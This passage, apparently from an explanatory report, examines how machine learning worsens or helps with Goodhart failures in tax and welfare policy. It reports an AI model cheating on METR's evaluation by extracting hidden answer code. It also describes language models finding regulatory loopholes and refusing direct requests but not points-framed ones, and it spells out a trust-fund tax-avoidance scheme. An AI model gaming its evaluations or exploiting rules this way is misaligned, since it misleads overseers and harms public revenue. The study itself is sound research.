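Supporters can fairly reply that conventional models also omit responses. The Saez formula, for example, assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, when the planner raised the rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins, which only the best builder earned, she bought fewer materials. The price of materials fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although the higher rate did not apply to them.

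An ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. In the revenue-maximising formula for Britain's top earners, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 41 per cent, while 3 gives 17 per cent. The higher value describes four simulated workers and should not guide tax policy, but the gap shows that a formula can go badly wrong when people trade with each other.

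The conventional approach has the advantage that economists estimate the taxable income elasticity from real tax returns. The estimate therefore includes the effect of anything people did to lower their declared income, even methods no economist had thought of, whereas a simulator includes only the methods its designers allowed. But a simulator can examine a schedule that no country has tried, while the elasticity measures responses to past tax rules. The two are more useful together, because economists can use simulations to find new schedules and tax records to check whether the simulated responses are about the right size.

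An obvious test would be to simulate a reform whose results are known, such as Britain's 50 per cent tax rate, and check whether the simulated company directors take their dividends early. Simulated workers trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the AI Economist, could pass only if the designers let them own companies and told them about the new rate a year ahead. Language models could pass by reproducing what happened in 2010, which their training data probably covers, rather than by predicting it.

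## How machine learning changes the size and speed of these failures

A planner that compares millions of simulated tax schedules will tend to choose one that its simulator overrates. This is one of several ways machine learning may make Goodhart failures larger or faster. Researchers have shown some of these effects in working systems and modelled others in equations or simulations, but the rest are conjectures. Britain's corset and Europe's emissions test failed without machine learning, so the question is what machine learning adds.

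### When a harder search does harm

Suppose a ministry has evaluated 1,000 training schemes, whose true benefits are spread evenly from £0 to £1,000 a trainee. The evaluations are exact, except that clerical mistakes added £10,000 to ten of them at random. If the ministry funds the 100 schemes with the best scores, it gets the ten schemes with mistaken scores and 90 excellent ones, with an average true benefit of about £909. If it funds only the top ten, all of them have mistaken scores, and the average falls to £500, no better than choosing at random.

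The harm comes from rare but very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They proved that the effect of choosing options with ever higher M depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error distribution).

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, extreme errors are so rare that a harder search keeps improving the goal. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which makes extreme errors more common, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. Under a power law, extreme errors are even more common, and the goal rises, peaks and falls back to its average, as it did for the ministry.

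A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives little protection in the power-law case. If the correlation is ρ, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, this means choosing at least about half the options. With a correlation of 0.99, it means choosing at least 14 per cent. Choosing only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a program that picks the best of a million options is far more selective than that.

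These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped this assumption. When the goal and the error both followed bell curves, a harder search still improved the goal as long as the goal varied more than the error. But in a constructed example where the worst options tended to have the largest errors, the search drove the goal to its lowest possible value. A tax simulator that leaves out emigration could have errors like this, because it would be most wrong about the tax schedules that drive the most people away.

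Sometimes the goal has the thicker tail, and then the measure remains an excellent guide even at the extreme. Tax evasion may be like this, since a few people hide enormous sums. This could partly explain why auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found so much money in the IRS's old records.

The harm from a harder search has therefore been modelled but not observed. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Until such studies are done for economic policy, an official who knows only that a proxy has tracked her goal well in the past cannot tell whether a harder search will help.

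### Programs that exploit the scoring

A capable program may also find ways to score well that its designers ruled out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

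| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, but it thinks the wording of tasks and prompts also affects the rate.

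METR's result shows that a program in a working system can exploit a score until the score means very little. But the result concerns software tests, and evidence from one model cannot show that more capable models cheat more.

### Retraining on reactions to the last rule

When a model goes out of date, its owners usually retrain it on newer data. Machine learning can make this easy enough to do every month, but the newer data include people's reactions to the old model.

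*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone gaming the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same fast road, which then jams.

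A simple tax example shows what retraining can do. Suppose that the tax base is 100 − 100t when the rate is t, and that the government wants to maximise revenue minus a penalty of 100t² for the hardship the tax causes. Each year it treats the latest base, B, as fixed and maximises tB − 100t², which gives a rate of B/200.

| Year | Base the government assumes | Rate it sets | Base after people react |
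|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.375 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 0.3125 | 68.75 |
| Eventually | 66.7 | 0.333 | 66.7 |

Once the rate reaches a third, the forecast matches the outcome and further retraining leaves the rate unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule performatively stable. This rule raises 22.2 in revenue, and after a penalty of 11.1 the net value is 11.1.

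A government that allowed for the reaction would instead maximise t(100 − 100t) − 100t², which gives a rate of 0.25 and a net value of 12.5. Retraining reaches this rate in the second year but does not stay there, because a government that treats the resulting base of 75 as fixed would raise the rate. That government would think the better rate was a mistake. It would keep the stable rate, which passes the usual check of comparing the forecast with the outcome.

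Retraining may also fail to settle on a stable rate. If the penalty is only 40t², the government sets a rate of B/80, and the stable rate is 0.56. Starting from 0.6, the rate moves to 0.5, 0.625, 0.47 and then 0.66, and the swings keep growing. If the law keeps the rate between 0 and 100 per cent, the government ends up switching between those limits every year.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, gives the condition under which retraining is sure to settle as

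ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the objective curves around its best point, and β is how strongly the data affect the objective's slope. In the tax example, ε is 100, β is 1, and γ is twice the number in the penalty. The first penalty satisfies the condition because its γ is 200, which is more than 100, but the second fails because its γ is only 80.

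Using older data or retraining more often can calm the swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining settles in more cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the example with the smaller penalty, averaging the last two years' bases would be enough to make the rate settle. With more frequent retraining, if only half of people's reaction happens before the government next changes the rate, each swing is an eighth the size of the one before. But both methods lead to the stable rate of 0.56, not the best rate of 0.36.

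Even the best prediction rule is best only for the objective that someone chose. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to loans. Suppose that risky borrowers would default 70 per cent of the time and safe ones 30 per cent if the bank predicted 50 per cent for everyone. Each point the bank adds to or subtracts from that prediction moves the true rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable rule predicts 75 and 25 per cent, and both predictions come true. The rule with the smallest average squared error predicts 83 and 17 per cent, and the true rates are 77 and 23. This rule exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its average error is smaller because its predictions make people's outcomes more predictable. A bank that cared only about prediction error would therefore have a reason to cause defaults among its riskier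 customers.

These results all come from models. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real data set, but they had to simulate how people reacted. They also proved that the stable rule is close to the best one if people react only a little and the objective curves sharply enough. The problem is therefore most serious for policies that provoke a strong response.

### Language models and loopholes

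Taxpayers and firms can use machine learning too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a writer who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". The writer guesses that the AI would find new hacks, some beyond human understanding. That remains a conjecture, but several teams have tested smaller versions of the idea.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations without the amendments that had later closed loopholes. They gave a language model the rules and a list of outcomes that earned points, but did not ask it to look for loopholes. In one case, the model played a traveller who gained a point for every dollar saved on a flight. A second language model judged each plan's likely outcome and awarded the points.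 Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and the first model trained on the results.

After ten rounds, the model's plans had exploited 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments closed. In a simulation of the rules on shifting company profits abroad, the figure was 80 per cent. When penalties were raised twentyfold, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but there was little effect on how many it found. When the researchers extended five simulations to 100 rounds, the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans fitted the wording of the new rules more closely but often exploited the same underlying weakness.

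The model may have read about many of these loopholes, since they were public knowledge. To test this, Liu and colleagues also planted loopholes in rules for invented worlds. The trained model found 52 per cent of them, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the untrained model found 61 per cent when asked for the same number of plans, and 54 per cent on the real regulations. Much of the ability therefore existed before the training, although a model trained first on the real regulations did better on the invented ones. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage.

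In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models on 36 known tax-avoidance strategies under actual American tax law. For each strategy, they gave the models the relevant legal texts, background facts and goals, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview had produced 11 workable plans and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 seven. One of o1-preview's plans appeared to be new.

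That plan uses a trust fund that makes two opposite bets. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund, and one bet loses $1 million while the other gains $1 million. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives her a loss of $900,000 to set against her other income. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce her share to 10 per cent. When the fund closes the winning bet later that year, her taxable gain is $100,000. She reports a net loss of $800,000, although the fund has lost nothing overall.

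The models were much worse at recognising a bad plan. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy would fail. Claude 4 still called 20 of the 36 altered strategies viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 called 14 viable and OpenAI's o3 called 12. An expert would therefore have to check every proposal. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

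### Cheaper responses

The tests show that language models can produce workable tax plans, but not that taxpayers are using them this way. If taxpayers do, the main effect may be to change who avoids tax. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert time to reconstruct and check each strategy. At that rate, nine hours of advice costs more than $9,000, which is not worth paying to save $3,000 in tax. If software cut the cost to $300, many more people would find the same strategy worthwhile.

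The same reasoning applies to any recorded feature. In the simple model of manipulation costs, halving the cost of changing a feature doubles how much people change it. AI-assisted reviews of medical records could lower the cost of changing insurers' diagnosis codes, and so lead to larger changes. This is a conjecture, because the response also depends on penalties and on how quickly officials close loopholes.

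Models' safeguards may not prevent them from finding weaknesses in rules. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models often refused when asked directly to find such weaknesses, but almost never when asked to earn as many points as possible.

### One model for many agencies

Agencies might share a model to save money, or because they buy from the same supplier. Suppose five aid programmes each pay a family £1 for every point on a score. If each score depends on a different feature, the family has to manipulate five features to raise all five payments. If all five programmes use the same score, changing one feature pays five times as much for the same effort. In the manipulation-cost model, the family would change that feature five times as far, making every programme's score less accurate.

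If programmes shared a model, their mistakes would also fall on the same people. Suppose five programmes each wrongly reject one family in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one family in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five. If they share a model, it could be as many as one in ten. But a shared model can also learn from more data, and one correction fixes it everywhere. This argument is a conjecture, and it isn't specific to machine learning, since agencies can also share a simple formula, as they did in Colombia.

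### Rules that nobody understands

When a model is complicated, the officials who use it may not see what it omits. An official who sees that a score depends on text messages can ask how easily people could send fewer, but she cannot ask this about a pattern across hundreds of features that nobody has described to her. Such failures probably last longer before anyone notices them, but this too is a conjecture.

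In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy made the formulas harder to game, because participants often guessed wrongly about them. This gives some support to defenders of complicated models, who argue that people cannot easily game a rule they do not understand. But the formulas used only three features, so the experiment does not show that complexity helps. If officials published a complicated model, applicants could use software to find the easiest change that would alter the decision.

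Secrecy is also weak against people who can make many attempts, like the Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards. The model trained by Liu and colleagues had no access to the simulator's workings either. It learned from the rules, the points on offer and its own scores. Secrecy probably works best when each person gets only a few decisions and cannot compare them with other people's.

### How machine learning can help

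The strongest argument against the claim that machine learning makes these failures worse is that many of them came from crude forecasts of how people would react. Even forecasters who allow for a response often use a single elasticity for everyone. Suppose that half the summer visitors to the seaside town are on business and never react to the hotel tax, while a fifth of the tourists stay away when it rises, so that nights fall by a tenth overall. In winter, when only a tenth of visitors are tourists, the same rise would reduce nights by 2 per cent. Machine learning can estimate separate responses for many groups at once, if the data contain enough changes in the tax to learn from.

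Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the best rule is usually harder to find than a stable one, because officials need to know how people would react to rules they have not tried. Experiments can provide that information. In the tax example with the 100t² penalty, a government could charge 20 per cent in some towns, 25 in others and 33 in the rest. The net values would be 12, 12.5 and 11.1, so it could find the best of these rates without knowing the equation for the base. Software could then concentrate on the most promising rates, much as the new audit method for the IRS concentrated on risky returns. But a short experiment would miss slow reactions, and people might shop in the town with the lowest tax.

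Governments can also use the tools that find loopholes for taxpayers. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) simulated a company with a valuable patent that did business in four countries. Its sales were the same however it arranged its subsidiaries, so its profit after tax should have been about the same. Their program tried many arrangements and found steep jumps in profit. The most profitable arrangements relied heavily on two Dutch tax provisions that were part of a real scheme, the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which had saved companies billions of dollars in tax.

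The researchers had chosen the relevant laws in advance, so their program rediscovered a known scheme. They also had to turn those laws into computer code, which would be expensive for a whole tax system. Language models can help with this work but are not yet reliable on their own. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in American tax law with only one of the three prompting methods tested. The study concluded that reliable detection also needs a program that applies formal logic.

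Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules in this way before they take effect. In their simulation of American drug patents, the model first found loopholes that Congress and the Supreme Court had dealt with in 2003 and 2013, and then others that bills in Congress are meant to close. A legislator could have used such a list if lawyers had checked it. Asking the model to check its own plans would not be enough, because it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found.

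A taxpayer using these tools would need to find only one loophole that works, while a government would have to find and close them all. But a government can close a loophole for everyone at once, and it can search a law for loopholes before the law takes effect, when nobody has used them yet. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tried to favour the government by giving all 36 strategies to IRS researchers and publishing only five.

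Machine learning could plausibly speed up the detection of gaming as well. A computer could have searched Colombia's interview records for copied answers every month, although this would not have needed machine learning. But Fratrič and colleagues note that even the best methods for detecting tax evasion struggle with evaders who keep changing their behaviour. Officials must also act on what they detect, which Europe has been slow to do with plug-in hybrids.

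### Evidence from policies in use

There is little evidence from deployed policy on either side. The evidence on the IRS's choice of label comes from simulations on old records, and American insurers' coding figures do not yet show how much AI has added. Colombia has used machine learning in its poverty score since 2021, so it is a good place to study whether officials and families find the new score harder to manipulate than the old one.

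Success can be hard to recognise in such a study. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, those students graduate and the predictions look wrong. A model retrained on the results might classify similar students as not at risk, and the district might stop helping them. To learn whether the predictions were wrong or the help worked, the district would have to withhold help from some students at random, or introduce it in some schools before others.
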